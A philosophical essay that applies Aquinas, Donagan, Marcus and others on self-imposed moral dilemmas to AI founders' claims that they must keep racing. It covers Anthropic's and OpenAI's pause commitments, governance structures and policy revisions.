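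The hardest case for Capreolus is a kind of slander that Mann discusses. A man ruins someone's reputation by unjustly revealing something true, for example by betraying a confidence. He owes it to his victim to restore it, but could do so only by lying, which Aquinas thinks is always wrong. Aquinas says he should instead compensate his victim in some other way chosen by an arbiter. Mann thinks this advice implies that the man can't do what he ought to do, because compensation is only a substitute. A follower of Capreolus could answer that once restoring the reputation requires a lie, the man no longer has a duty to restore it, only a duty to compensate his victim. Mann and the follower would give the man the same advice, but Mann would add that he is doing wrong even while following it.

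Mann also uses an example from noughts and crosses. Your opponent starts in the centre and you carelessly take a side square when you should have taken a corner. If your opponent plays well, you will soon have two open rows to block and only one move. The rules for blocking each row are sound. You are stuck because of a mistake you can't take back, unlike the vain man, who is still making his.

Mann's definition of a "weak" dilemma captures the vain man's position. A person is in one if:

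1. the person faces the dilemma only because of a wrongful or mistaken condition of their own making;
2. the person can still do something, permissible in itself, that would end or change that condition;
3. doing it would let the person avoid both of the wrongs.

Under these conditions, people are trapped only as long as they keep a fault they could give up. The theologian Edmund Santurri argued that people who can escape this way were never in a dilemma, since they had an innocent third option. Mann replied that the third option is the repair that ends the dilemma. They disagree about whether to call this a dilemma, but neither would accept that the sinful priest had no choice.

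### Applying the exit test to the race

An AI company's leaders continue the race by approving training runs and buying chips. If racing is a fault, it is one they are still committing. Falling behind, which a founder may fear, is a moral failure only if the company ought to be in front. A founder who should not be racing can stop, and he then avoids building recklessly without neglecting a duty to lead.

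Other faults, if they are faults, can't be undone by stopping. A founder can't withdraw methods that rivals have already read, or take back money from a competitor he helped to fund. (How much any of this contributed to the race is a separate question.) If these acts still left him facing two wrongs, he would fail the third condition and be more like the man who betrayed a confidence.

Suppose such a founder wants to make amends and believes he can do so only by building a still more powerful system to defend people against the ones he helped bring about. Aquinas's advice to the slanderer suggests that the founder should find another way to make amends if building the system would be wrong. The comparison is imperfect, because Aquinas thinks lying is always wrong and few people think that about training a large model. But a founder who cites past damage as a reason to keep racing has to explain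 why racing is a permissible way to repair it.

A founder may also sincerely believe that he is obliged to race. Aquinas would say that he does wrong if he acts against this belief, but that the belief doesn't excuse him if he formed it negligently. The belief usually depends on a prediction that less careful people would otherwise win the race. This prediction is convenient for someone who wants to build AI anyway, so he has a duty to check it, and perhaps to ask people who don't work for him. If he has checked and is still wrong, his error looks more like an honest mistake about a circumstance, which Aquinas excuses.

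The founders' main answer to the exit test is to deny the second condition by arguing that stopping is not permissible, because the world needs a careful company at the frontier. Aquinas's examples don't settle this, since nobody needed the vain man to stay vain. But if founders have such a duty and it outweighs the danger, then continuing isn't a fault, and Aquinas would tell them to continue. So on his view founders can stop if racing is wrong and carry on with a clear conscience if it isn't, and they face no dilemma either way. To claim dirty hands, they would have to agree with Walzer that an act can be right and still be a real wrong.

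### Whether one company's stopping would matter

In Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026), Marina Favaro and Jack Clark explain why the company does not stop alone. They say a pause by a single laboratory is "achievable immediately" but would accomplish much less than a coordinated one. It would change which company leads without creating the wider deliberation they think is missing. A meaningful pause would require several well-resourced laboratories in several countries to stop under the same conditions, and each to be able to verify that the others had. Training runs are far easier to hide than missile silos, and a laboratory that carried on in secret could take the lead. Favaro and Clark expect that Anthropic would slow down or pause if the other developers near the frontier verifiably did the same.

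The words "achievable immediately" concede that the exit is open. What remains is whether Anthropic may take it, and the argument that stopping only changes who leads is too weak to show that it may not. Let $R_{\text{stay}}$ be the risk of catastrophe if the company carries on and $R_{\text{stop}}$ the risk if it stops alone. If stopping only changed who led, then

$$R_{\text{stop}} \approx R_{\text{stay}}$$

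and the company could leave without making anything worse. The new leader would presumably deliver the medical cures too. A duty to stay requires $R_{\text{stop}}$ to be higher than $R_{\text{stay}}$, and by enough to justify taking part in something so dangerous. Favaro and Clark do give a reason to think it might be higher, which is that a slowdown that simply lets the least cautious developers catch up "could leave everyone less safe." This is the claim that founders need to establish, and it depends on how much less careful the next company in line would be.

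Amodei's promise that Anthropic would stop if it came to think safe AI impossible fits awkwardly with the argument about who leads. If Anthropic reached that conclusion and its rivals did not, they would carry on, and its departure would again change only the leader. He evidently accepts that some things are too dangerous for his company to build even if others are going to build them. That is a serious commitment, but its condition is very demanding. The promise would not require a company to stop if it believed that safe AI is possible in principle but that nobody is likely to achieve it at the present speed.

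Critics think a leading company's exit would do much more than change which company leads. *What if Anthropic unilaterally paused capabilities*, a post on the forum LessWrong, responded to the June essay by proposing that Anthropic stop improving its models for three months, put all its resources into safety, let outsiders verify the pause and ask other laboratories to join. The post argues that this would put enormous pressure on OpenAI and Google DeepMind, since Altman and Hassabis have both said, in effect, that they would stop if the others did. Anthropic's offer is also conditional on the others. Even if all three companies mean what they say, they may keep racing because none has gone first.

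The post's best evidence is the response to Anthropic's decision to hold back general release of Mythos, a model that was good at hacking, and give it only to selected companies. Claudia Plattner, the head of Germany's information-security agency, responded by calling for a German AI safety institute, which the post's author had not expected. The author also thinks that refusing to let the Pentagon use Claude for every legal purpose looked commercially risky but seems to have helped Anthropic more than it hurt.

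Several commenters were unconvinced. One thought Mythos was persuasive because the danger was specific and easy to understand, and that pausing over a vaguer fear, then restarting without much progress, would not send the same signal. Another pointed out that financial institutions had separately warned the US Treasury about Mythos, so governments were not reacting only to Anthropic's restraint. Others said Anthropic could do this only once, that it might work better when more researchers elsewhere were worried, or that the company was more likely to bring about a coordinated pause by gaining market share and influence first.

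The Mythos episode suggests that one company's sacrifice can prompt governments to act. It doesn't show that a pause would prompt rivals to act, because calling for a safety institute is a much smaller step than halting training. Anthropic has since made a smaller sacrifice without waiting for others, by committing to embed outside evaluators with access like that of employees. Amodei notes that a White House accord then advocated similar steps across the industry. That is mildly encouraging for the critics, though a company gives up far less by embedding evaluators than by surrendering its lead.

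In the comments, the post's author also argues that it doesn't matter who leads. If a smart enough AI can work out how to make AI safe, whichever company leads will use one, because no company wants to lose control of its own systems. If the problem is really hard, it makes no difference which company causes the catastrophe. This argument leaves out the possibility that the problem is solvable, but only by a company that takes more care than its rivals would. Anthropic's strategy and any duty it has to stay in the race both depend on that possibility.

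Even then, the duty might be to remain in the field without keeping the lead. In a footnote to his November essay, Amodei says that a company that isn't leading can still draw its rivals toward safer practices, though not quite as powerfully. He also says that Anthropic has at many points given up revenue or substantial parts of its lead for the sake of its mission. The priest could stop sinning without leaving the priesthood, and a founder who thinks that racing is wrong might likewise be able to stop racing without giving up the company.

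## Donagan on why only wrongdoers face dilemmas

The Australian-American philosopher Alan Donagan (d. 1991) built Aquinas's distinction between people trapped by their own fault and people trapped through no fault into a secular moral theory. He held that a sound moral system never leaves someone who has obeyed it with only wrong options. People who have broken its rules may have only wrong options left, but he thought this showed no flaw in the rules. If he is right, an AI founder who claims to face a real dilemma is also admitting to earlier wrongdoing.

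Donagan made the argument in the fifth chapter of *The Theory of Morality* (1977) and defended it in a 1984 paper, "Consistency in Rationalist Moral Systems." In a paper published in 1993, after his death, he compared genuine dilemmas with spurious ones and allowed that people may use the term for any predicament with "moral considerations both for and against a proposed course of action." *Are there genuine moral dilemmas?* (Selimbegović, 2023) begins with this definition. AI leaders face dilemmas in this loose sense, but so does anyone deciding whether to report a colleague for padding an expense claim. Donagan's argument concerns the strict sense, in which a person will do wrong whatever they choose.

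### Rules that an obedient person can always follow

Morality, as Donagan understood it, works much like a highway code. A driver who obeys the signals should never find that going forward, reversing and stopping are all illegal. But a driver who runs a red light may get stuck in the junction with pedestrians in front, traffic behind and a sign that forbids stopping. Nobody would rewrite the code for his benefit, since he would not be stuck if he had followed it.

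Let $H$ mean that a person has obeyed every moral rule so far, and let $P(x)$ mean that option $x$ is permissible. Donagan's claim is that

$$H \rightarrow \exists x\,P(x)$$

This leaves open what happens when $H$ is false, and Donagan accepted that some wrongdoers have no permissible option. He worked in the tradition of Kant, who wrote that "a conflict of duties and obligations is inconceivable" (quoted in Monkman 2018, *Damned If You Do, Damned If You Don't*).

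According to *The Theory of Morality ch 5* (2010), a reader's summary of the chapter, Donagan argued that a system with several strict rules can meet this condition. He was answering a bishop named Kirk, who thought that only a system with a single principle could rule out conflicts in advance. Donagan replied that absolute prohibitions can easily coexist. For example, bans on lying and killing need never clash, because a person can refrain from both at once. He did not need to rank the rules, and unlike the philosopher Peter Geach, he did not rely on God to prevent conflicts.

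Duties to help are harder to reconcile, since helping one person can mean neglecting another or breaking a rule. Donagan thought the duty to help leaves open how to do it, so nobody violates it by helping in one way instead of another. He also thought it never permits a forbidden act, because of what he called the Pauline principle, after St Paul: "It is impermissible to do evil that good may come of it." A surgeon may not kill one patient for organs that would save five others. She ought to save lives, but not by murder, so her duties don't conflict.

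Under the same principle, Walzer's politician would not face a moral dilemma. If torturing the rebel leader is wrong, the politician must refuse, however many people the bombs kill. If the circumstances make torture permissible, he does nothing wrong by ordering it. His decision is terrible either way, but he never has to do wrong, so an innocent person can't get dirty hands by doing the right thing.

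Donagan's view depends largely on the strict rules being bans on actions, because a person can obey any number of those by not acting. *The Moral Theory Behind Moral Dilemmas* argues that philosophers could settle the debate over dilemmas by asking whether morality also includes an absolute ban on allowing certain things to happen. If it does, not acting can also be wrong, and Donagan's rules could conflict. A prospective AI founder who has done no wrong and thinks that building AI is forbidden can simply not build it. To face a dilemma, this person would also need an equally strict duty not to let anyone else build it, which is much more than most people think a private citizen owes.

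### Two promises

Suppose a violinist promises two couples that she will play at their weddings, which are on the same afternoon and two hundred miles apart. She knows this when she takes the second booking, but she wants both deposits. Each couple is now entitled to her performance, and she will wrong one of them whatever she does. Yet there is nothing wrong with the rule that people should keep their promises, or with the rule that they should not promise what they know they can't do. She could have followed both rules by turning down the second booking.

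Suppose instead that one wedding is in the morning and the other in the evening, and a storm closes the road between them. Donagan has to say that this violinist faces no dilemma, because she did nothing wrong. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he thought moral rules carry tacit conditions that explain their apparent exceptions. The natural condition here is that a promise made in good faith lapses if keeping it becomes impossible, and sensible couples understand this when they accept one. She should call, apologize and return the deposit, but she hasn't cheated anybody. The violinist who double-booked can't appeal to this condition, because she knew about the clash when she made the second promise.

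A critic may suspect that Donagan can make his claim that the innocent never face dilemmas true simply by inventing a tacit condition whenever an innocent person's duties conflict. The condition on promises is not invented in this way, since people would accept it even if they had never heard of moral dilemmas. But a defender of Donagan has to find equally natural conditions for every other duty, and it is far from certain that they exist.

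Donagan had a precept for people in the double-booker's position: "When you must choose between evils, choose the least." He thought some wrongs are graver than others, though he denied that acts can be more or less impermissible. If one couple can easily find another violinist, breaking her promise to them is the less grave wrong, so she ought to choose it. But she still wrongs them, and she can't claim to have done right by them.

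Mann calls the lesser-evil principle that Gratian endorsed "a kind of devil's gambit" because it encourages people to think that choosing evil is sometimes permissible. Donagan's version largely avoids this danger because he thinks only someone already in the wrong needs the principle. On his view, an innocent person always has an option better than the lesser evil.

### What a founder admits by claiming a dilemma

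Donagan's view, like Aquinas's, reverses the origin condition in the forfeiture argument. Let $D$ mean that a founder faces a dilemma, $W$ that the founder's own wrongdoing produced it, and $C$ that the founder may claim it:

$$D \rightarrow W \ \text{(Donagan)}, \qquad C \rightarrow \neg W \ \text{(origin condition)}$$

Since nobody may claim a dilemma that they don't have, $C$ also implies $D$. Together, these implications make $C$ false for everyone. A critic who accepted both Donagan's view and the origin condition could reject the AI founders' claim without knowing anything about them, and could reject Sophie's in the same way. An objection that applies to everyone has little value against the founders. Critics who agree with Donagan should drop the origin condition and instead ask the founders either to admit an earlier wrong or to stop talking about a dilemma.

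A founder who thinks that entering the field was right can't also claim to face a dilemma. Amodei would lose little by giving up that claim, because he defends Anthropic's strategy and describes a middle way through the dangers. On Donagan's view, there is a right answer for him to find, though it might be very hard to find and might be to stop. McConnell (1978), in *Moral Dilemmas and Consistency in Ethics*, compared such cases with history and physics, where people can have evidence for two conflicting hypotheses without doubting that one of them is correct.

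McConnell also noticed that people who seem to be in a dilemma ask for advice beforehand and often worry afterwards that they chose wrongly. This makes sense if they are looking for a right answer. If they knew the dilemma was genuine, an adviser could only tell them that they ought to do each of two incompatible things. Amodei's old question about whether to work in the field at all looks like a request for a right answer rather than a complaint that there isn't one.

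Defenders of dilemmas can reply that people ask for advice because they can't tell whether their dilemma is genuine. McConnell answered that if nobody can ever tell, there is no reason to believe in genuine dilemmas. But there may be reason to believe that some dilemmas are genuine even if nobody can tell which, just as the director of a large museum may have good reason to think that some of its paintings are forgeries without being able to say which.

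On Donagan's view, a founder who claims to face a dilemma has to admit to an earlier wrong, but not necessarily to founding the company. The wrong could be a later act, such as rushing out a model to spoil a rival's launch, if that act produced the conflict. Wrongdoing also doesn't always produce a dilemma. Donagan's claim doesn't require that it does, and Mann is unsure whether even Aquinas thought so. A critic who proved that a founder should have stayed out of the race would therefore still have to show that the founder has no innocent option today.

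The confession also makes a dilemma a poor excuse. *A Moral Argument Against Moral Dilemmas* (Sayre-McCord, 2013) defines a genuine dilemma as a situation in which an agent does something wrong no matter what, where "wrong" means that blame or guilt is appropriate. Sayre-McCord observes that the less "wrong" implies, the less it matters whether dilemmas exist. A leader who claims a dilemma in Sayre-McCord's full sense concedes that people may blame him whatever he decides.

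### Sophie and other innocent people

Sophie did nothing wrong to end up in front of the guard. If every option she had was wrong, including refusing to choose, then Donagan's view is false and a blameless founder could face a dilemma too.

Donagan's allies reply, as other opponents of dilemmas do, that she need only save one child or the other. Brink (1994), in *Moral conflict and its structure*, extends this to every conflict that neither requirement wins. He would replace

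$$O(A) \wedge O(B) \qquad \text{with} \qquad O(A \vee B)$$

Brink's proposal matches how most people think about charity. If someone can afford one worthwhile gift and there are several good causes, nobody says they do wrong whichever they pick. The proposal also avoids a contradiction that arises if Sophie ought to save her son and ought to save her daughter. Since saving her daughter means not saving her son, it seems to follow that she ought not to save him, which would make saving him both required and forbidden. The Stanford Encyclopedia considers this a better logical argument against dilemmas than the usual one from "ought" implies "can," because even most defenders of dilemmas regard it as basic that one act can't be both required and forbidden.

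But the guard is asking Sophie to condemn a child, not to make a donation, and a mother might reasonably think it wrong to name either one. The Stanford Encyclopedia therefore treats her case, if it is a real dilemma, as one in which every option is forbidden rather than one in which two acts are required. Vallentyne (1989), in *Two types of moral dilemmas*, argues that dilemmas of the first kind are much harder to rule out on conceptual grounds. If every option is forbidden, it doesn't follow that any act is required, unless we also assume that an act is required whenever all its alternatives are forbidden.

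Gowans (1994) disagrees with Donagan. He argues that wrongdoing is sometimes inescapable, because people's responsibilities to one another can conflict, and violating them is wrong even then. He accepts that deliberation cannot coherently end in a decision to do two incompatible things. So Sophie can reach a single decision, and a friend can help her reach it, but she may still wrong the child she gives up. This is also a good answer to McConnell's point about advice.

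Yet most people would say that the guard wronged the child and Sophie did not. If she blamed herself years later, a friend who told her she had done nothing wrong would be telling the truth, not just being kind. This favours Donagan, though he still has to explain why we would think less of Sophie if she felt only a bystander's regret. Even if Gowans is right about her, her case helps AI founders very little, because she had no choice about being in the camp and every founder could have declined to start a company.

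Pruss (2014), in *Real dilemmas and conscience*, raises another objection. Suppose a bad friend convinces you that you made two incompatible promises and then forgot about them. You have good reason to believe him, but it isn't true. No promise binds you, but Pruss thinks your conscience obliges you to do both things, and you did nothing wrong to cause this. Donagan could reply that a sensible conscience would tell you to keep the weightier promise. But you would still believe you were wronging the other person, and anyone who thinks it always wrong to act against conscience must say that you are trapped. Pruss concludes that it would be more stable to deny real dilemmas altogether, or to say that they arise only when something has gone wrong, though not necessarily through the fault of the person facing them.

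### What wrongdoers ought to do now

Thomas Hill takes the first course. He accepts that people are often guilty, but holds that at each new moment they ought "to decide conscientiously and to act rightly from that point on." On his view, the violinist who double-booked herself has a right thing to do today, just as she would if a dishonest agent had made the second booking in her name. So does a founder who should never have entered the race, and the founder therefore has no dilemma.

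In 1978 McConnell set self-imposed cases aside and reserved the term "genuine moral dilemma" for people who were not at fault. In his Stanford Encyclopedia entry, he gives a practical reason for siding with Hill. Wrongdoing is so common that a moral theory would have limited value if wrongdoers could not use it to decide what to do next.

The argument that Sophie's dilemma would make one act both required and forbidden applies equally to the violinist, and a contradiction can't be true just because she is at fault. Donagan's precept requires her to play at one wedding, but her promise to the other couple forbids it. He needs a way to say that, given what she has done, she ought to break that promise but still has a duty to keep it.

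An obligation of this kind, which applies because someone has broken or will break an earlier one, is a contrary-to-duty obligation. The philosopher Roderick Chisholm showed in 1963 that such obligations are surprisingly hard to state. His example goes roughly like this:

1. Jones ought to go and help his neighbours.
2. It ought to be that if he goes, he tells them he is coming.
3. If he does not go, he ought not to tell them he is coming.
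4. He does not go.

All four statements can be true together, and none of them follows from the others. With $g$ for "Jones goes" and $t$ for "Jones tells them," the obvious translation is

$$O(g), \qquad O(g \rightarrow t), \qquad \neg g \rightarrow O(\neg t), \qquad \neg g$$

The first two lines imply $O(t)$, so Jones ought to tell his neighbours that he is coming. The last two imply $O(\neg t)$, so he ought not to tell them. The four lines therefore produce a contradiction, though each is sensible. Two rewrites would remove it, but neither fits what the English sentences mean. If the second line becomes $g \rightarrow O(t)$, it is true merely because Jones doesn't go. If the third becomes $O(\neg g \rightarrow \neg t)$, it follows from the first.

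Many logicians respond by treating an obligation as relative to a condition. They write $O(t \mid g)$ for "Jones ought to tell his neighbours he is coming, given that he goes" and $O(\neg t \mid \neg g)$ for "he ought not to tell them, given that he doesn't." These are compatible because they assume different conditions. The drawback is that if Jones is in fact staying at home, we can't infer from his duty to go that he ought to tell his neighbours he is coming.

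An AI founder can be in the same position as Jones. Suppose that he should have stayed out of the race, and that staying out would have meant not training frontier models. Suppose also that, having entered, he ought to keep training them because stopping would now make things worse. By Chisholm's steps, he both ought and ought not to train them. The conflict disappears once we state the condition on which each obligation depends. A critic who tells him "you should not be building this" and an employee who tells him "you should carry on" can both be right, because the critic is thinking of the life in which he stayed out and the employee is thinking of the choices he has left.

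If we read Donagan's precept as a contrary-to-duty obligation, he and Hill give wrongdoers much the same advice, but they disagree about whether a person who follows it does a further wrong. Hill can say that the violinist wronged both couples when she double-booked, and that she now acts rightly by playing for one and compensating the other. But if the second couple called off their wedding, she would still have promised dishonestly, yet she would no longer let anyone down. This suggests that breaking the promise would have been a separate wrong, as Donagan thought, even though by then it was the best she could do.

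### A founder's choice in numbers

The risks of catastrophe below are invented. The two columns differ only in how dangerous the world would have been if the founder had never entered.

| What the founder does | Risk in the first case | Risk in the second case |
|---|---|---|
| Never enters | 5% | 12% |
| Enters and quits now | 10% | 10% |
| Enters and continues | 8% | 8% |

In the first case, continuing is the least evil now, because quitting would raise the risk from 8% to 10%. Perhaps rivals have already sped up in response to the company and would carry on without its influence. But staying out would have been better still, with a risk of 5%. The founder can truthfully claim that continuing lowers the risk by two percentage points, even though entering and continuing has raised it by three. The founder deserves little gratitude for that reduction, because entering added five points that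 would remain if the founder quit, and continuing removes only two of them.

Donagan would not decide the matter by these figures, because he was not a consequentialist. His precept applies only if quitting would also be wrong. If quitting is innocent and continuing is wrong, the Pauline principle requires the founder to quit, even though quitting raises the risk. One can fairly argue that quitting is wrong in the first case, since the founder would leave everyone exposed to a danger that he created and could still reduce. He would then face a real self-imposed dilemma, in which continuing would be the lesser wrong.

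If the first figure is 12%, continuing is still two points better than quitting, but the founder's decision to enter looks different. Entering and continuing has lowered the risk by four points, and even entering and then quitting would have been better than staying out. If risk is all that matters, he broke no duty by entering and has nothing to confess. His obligation to continue is then an ordinary one, and on Donagan's view he faces no dilemma.

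If the figure is 9%, entering lowers the risk when the founder continues but raises it when he quits. His entry is then defensible only if he was prepared to stay and had good reason to think he could.

None of this shows what a founder could have known at the start. He may have estimated 12% when the true figure was 5%. Donagan, like Aquinas, distinguished culpable from blameless ignorance, so whether this founder did wrong by entering depends on how carefully he made the estimate.

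The precept also covers every option a founder has, not just quitting and continuing. Suppose staying in the field at a slower pace, without trying to lead, would bring the risk down to 7%. Continuing at full speed would then not be the least evil, whichever figure is right for the risk without the company.

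## Marcus on the duty to avoid future conflicts

Unlike Donagan, the American logician Ruth Barcan Marcus (1921–2012) argued that a sound moral code can leave blameless people with only wrong options. In "Moral Dilemmas and Consistency" (1980), she also argued that people who know this have a duty to keep such situations from arising. If she is right, critics should ask AI founders what they did to avoid their dilemma while they still could.

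### Consistent rules that still collide

Marcus argued that a moral code can be consistent even if it sometimes makes people do wrong whatever they choose. Her example was what she called a silly card game. Two players split a shuffled deck, and each turns up one card at a time. Black cards beat red cards, and high cards beat low cards. If one player turns up the ace of hearts and the other the two of spades, each wins under one rule and loses under the other. The rules are still consistent, because a lucky shuffle could pair every card with one of the same color, and the players would then get through the whole deck without the rules conflicting.

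She therefore counted rules as consistent if people could obey all of them in at least one possible world, whatever circumstances arose there. Let $\text{Ob}(w,c)$ mean that people can obey all the rules in circumstance $c$ of world $w$. Marcus requires only the first of these formulas, while the strictest of her opponents want the second:

$$\exists w\,\forall c\;\text{Ob}(w,c) \qquad\qquad \forall w\,\forall c\;\text{Ob}(w,c)$$

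Marcus's consistency test is very lenient. A rule to stop at red lights and a rule to drive through them would pass it together, since people could obey both in a world without traffic lights. So the test can show that a code is consistent without showing that it is any good. The Stanford Encyclopedia adds that this kind of consistency doesn't help someone who is already facing a conflict. A defence lawyer owes her client confidentiality and the court candour, and these duties clash when the client lies under oath. She still faces that clash even if she could fulfil both duties in a world where clients never lie.

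Marcus responded by adding a second-order principle, one about how to live with the other rules. Under it, we should conduct our lives and "arrange our institutions so as to minimize predicaments of moral conflict." The lawyer could warn clients at the first meeting that she will not keep perjury secret, and the courts could write that exception into the rules. She would then be much less likely to have to betray anyone.

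### Whether the principle depends on guilt

Marcus's evidence for moral dilemmas is the guilt people feel after them. The standard case is Jean-Paul Sartre's student, whose brother died in the German offensive of 1940. The student wants to leave and fight, but he is his mother's only consolation. He will feel guilty whether he leaves her or stays out of the war. If guilt would be fitting either way, and is fitting only for someone who has done wrong, then he does wrong either way.

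Marcus went further than most defenders of dilemmas, Johnson explains in a master's thesis at McMaster University. She thought that even when one duty clearly outweighs another, the lesser duty survives and some guilt, however small, is fitting. Like Williams, she denied that a person who ought to do each of two things ought to do both. A coin can land heads and can land tails, but it can't do both at once, and she thought "ought" works the same way. After the student has chosen, there is still something he ought to have done and could have done but didn't.

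Johnson calls this argument circular, because Marcus infers dilemmas from guilt but needs dilemmas to show that the guilt is fitting. Marcus's opponents can say that the student should feel regret rather than guilt, since regret doesn't imply wrongdoing. They have some support from psychology. If moral emotions are quick, automatic responses, as many psychologists think, people will tend to feel guilty whenever they break a normally good rule, even when they were right to break it.

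Greenspan (1983) accepts some of what Marcus says about guilt but thinks she applies it too widely. A doctor who can save only one of two patients doesn't seem guilty of anything, and it would be unreasonable to feel guilty for keeping a weapon from a friend who has gone mad. Greenspan also thinks that when two obligations are equally strong, the moral code makes no recommendation, whereas Marcus thinks it makes two that conflict.

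These are good objections to Marcus's case for dilemmas, but her second-order principle can hold without it. Suppose the doctor feels only regret. She still has an excellent reason to ask the hospital for a second surgeon on call, because otherwise another patient may die. Guilt might make her more likely to ask, but she has that reason either way. Similarly, an AI executive doesn't have to feel guilty about one rushed release to see that the company should avoid having to rush the next one.

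### Avoiding conflict by avoiding commitments

A hermit with no friends, children or job would face very few moral conflicts, but it would be odd to recommend his life on moral grounds. The philosopher Martha Nussbaum told Bill Moyers in an interview (*Martha Nussbaum*) that conflicts happen every day "so long as you care deeply about more than one thing." Her example is a parent with a career, who can't rule out that some event will force her to neglect her child or her work. Nussbaum thinks people who give up commitments because they conflict become morally limited rather than purer.

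This shows that minimizing conflict can't be the only aim. Sensibly read, Marcus means that people should prevent conflicts when they can without giving up something more important. A parent, for example, can find reliable childcare without giving up the child or the career. The objection is less useful to AI founders, since few people would call someone morally stunted for declining to start an AI company. Founders who rely on it have to say what the world would have lost if they had stayed out, and that depends on their reasons for entering.

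People can also escape a conflict by dropping one of the duties. A company that has promised to pause when its models become dangerous, and then finds the promise expensive, can drop it. This removes the conflict but leaves the models as dangerous as before. Marcus ruled this out for moral principles. Card players may invent a rule to get past an awkward hand, because they only want a game they can play. But people who want to do the right thing should treat a conflict as a reason to change their circumstances, not their principles. Promises are a little different, since people can sometimes withdraw one honestly if they do it early enough.

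### A further duty instead of forfeiture

Marcus's view doesn't support the forfeiture argument. On her account, a person faces a dilemma when they have two obligations and can't fulfil both, however the conflict arose. The Stanford Encyclopedia notes that supporters of dilemmas generally attach little importance to whether a dilemma is self-imposed. The arsonist who can reach only one of two farmhouses still owes help to both families. Breaking his earlier duty not to put himself in that position gives the families another reason to blame him, but it doesn't cancel his duty to help them now.

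A critic who follows Marcus can therefore grant that a founder faces a real conflict and still ask what the founder did to prevent it. The critic doesn't have to show that founding the company was wrong, because someone who was right to enter the field could still have neglected every opportunity to make slowing down possible later. An appointed chief executive has the same duty from the first day in the job.

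Marcus's agreement that founders face a real dilemma does little to help their case, because she counts any conflict of duties as a dilemma, even one with an obvious right answer. By her standard, someone who misses lunch with a friend to take a child to hospital has faced a dilemma.

She also discussed dilemmas involving two people, in which each can do what he ought to do but they can't both succeed. The heads of the AI companies seem to think they are in this position. Herbst (2026), in *The Clause That Can’t Fire*, argues that the companies race because they fear one another, and that each chief executive "thinks he's the safe pair of hands." If $L_1$ means that the first company leads and $L_2$ that the second does, the two leaders believe

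$$O_1(L_1), \qquad O_2(L_2), \qquad \neg C(L_1 \wedge L_2)$$

At most one company can be the most careful, so if being the most careful creates a duty to lead, at most one leader has that duty. But each leader may keep acting on the belief that his company is the most careful, and he can't settle the matter by examining his own conscience. The leaders need an arrangement that someone else can enforce, or at least a promise made before they knew who would be ahead.

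### OpenAI's charter and its nonprofit

OpenAI made such a promise in its charter of April 2018. It said it worried about a late race to artificial general intelligence (AGI) that would leave no time for adequate safety precautions. If a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, OpenAI would "stop competing with and start assisting this project." It left the details to case-by-case agreements but said a typical trigger might be a better-than-even chance of success within two years.

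This is almost exactly what Marcus's principle calls for. A founder who fears a race promises in advance to leave it, when making the promise requires little sacrifice. The promise's weakness is that OpenAI decides whether a rival is safety-conscious and close enough. If Herbst is right about how these executives see each other, OpenAI's leaders are unlikely ever to conclude that a rival deserves their help. In late 2026 OpenAI had not stopped competing with Anthropic or Google.

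OpenAI's nonprofit was supposed to give the decision to people with less to gain. The organization began as a charity in 2015. When it created a company in 2019 to raise money, it capped investors' returns and left the charity's board in control, with a duty to humanity rather than to shareholders. In November 2023 the board dismissed Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, Altman returned within five days, and most of the directors who had dismissed him left the board.

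The dispute was about more than safety, but it showed that a board's legal power has little effect if the staff and investors can take the work elsewhere. OpenAI later planned to end the charity's control, then dropped the plan in May 2025 after talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware. A restructuring that October removed the cap on investors' returns and gave the charity, now called the OpenAI Foundation, about 26% of the company. The Foundation also kept the power to appoint the company's directors. Under this arrangement, which was still in place at the start of 2026, the Foundation can choose directors who would slow the company down, but its stake gains value if the company does well.

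### Anthropic's trust and its promise to pause

Anthropic set up its Long-Term Benefit Trust in 2023 for a similar purpose. The trustees have no financial stake in the company and elect a growing share of its directors, eventually a majority. Anthropic's shares began trading on the Nasdaq in November 2026, so the directors they elect must now consider public shareholders as well as private investors.

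The trust makes it easier for a board to slow down against investors' wishes, but it doesn't commit anyone to slowing down. Anthropic made that commitment in its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, adopted in September 2023, which matched levels of dangerous capability with the safeguards each would need. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes Anthropic as saying that the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" when safety procedures fell behind.

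The promise had some good effects. Anthropic (2026) reports that the promise led staff to build better filters against chemical and biological weapons, which the company began using in May 2025. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar policies within months of the first version, and California, New York and the European Union have since begun to require companies to publish such frameworks. The promise therefore helped to change the rules for other companies, as Marcus would have wanted.

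But on February 24, 2026, Anthropic replaced the policy with a third version that dropped the general promise to pause. It gave several reasons. Its models now passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer show that the risk was low, but the results didn't show that the risk was high either. A longer laboratory trial was also inconclusive, and such studies take so long that more powerful models are out by the time they finish. Governments had moved slowly, and politics had turned toward competitiveness and growth. Some of the later safeguards might also be impossible for one company to achieve alone. The research organization RAND had described its highest standard for protecting a model from theft as "currently not possible."

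The new policy separates what Anthropic will do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. In the current text, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company says of the industry-wide measures that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally." It promises to follow them when it can be confident that other relevant developers are doing the same. Let $d$ mean that a model has reached a dangerous level, $s$ that Anthropic takes the measures which that level calls for (pausing if it must), and $r$ that its rivals do likewise. For the most demanding measures, the promise has changed from

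$$O(s \mid d) \qquad \text{to} \qquad O(s \mid d \wedge r)$$

If every company made only the second promise, they would all keep their word whether everyone took the measures or nobody did.

Anthropic also publishes a roadmap of safety goals, which it calls public targets rather than hard commitments. It publishes reports on the risks of its models too, and outside experts must review some of these reports. Version 3.4 of the policy took effect on July 8, and Anthropic still listed it as current on December 2.

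Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely think it broke its word. He asks why anyone else should make such a commitment if Anthropic can't. In the company's defence, it changed the policy openly, and it says that the situation it feared, in which a careful developer pauses while careless ones carry on, had not yet arisen. A violinist who cancels a year before a wedding treats the couple much better than one who fails to turn up. But a promise to pause is worth having mainly because rivals might not pause, and Anthropic could have foreseen that it would have rivals in 2026. The company had hoped that by the time the hardest safeguards came due, governments would see the danger and help. When they didn't, it had no fallback, so it changed the promise.

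By Marcus's standard, the revision removed a conflict mostly by weakening a duty. The new reports and outside reviews change the circumstances somewhat, because they could give governments and rivals better evidence of the danger, but they are a modest replacement for a promise to stop.

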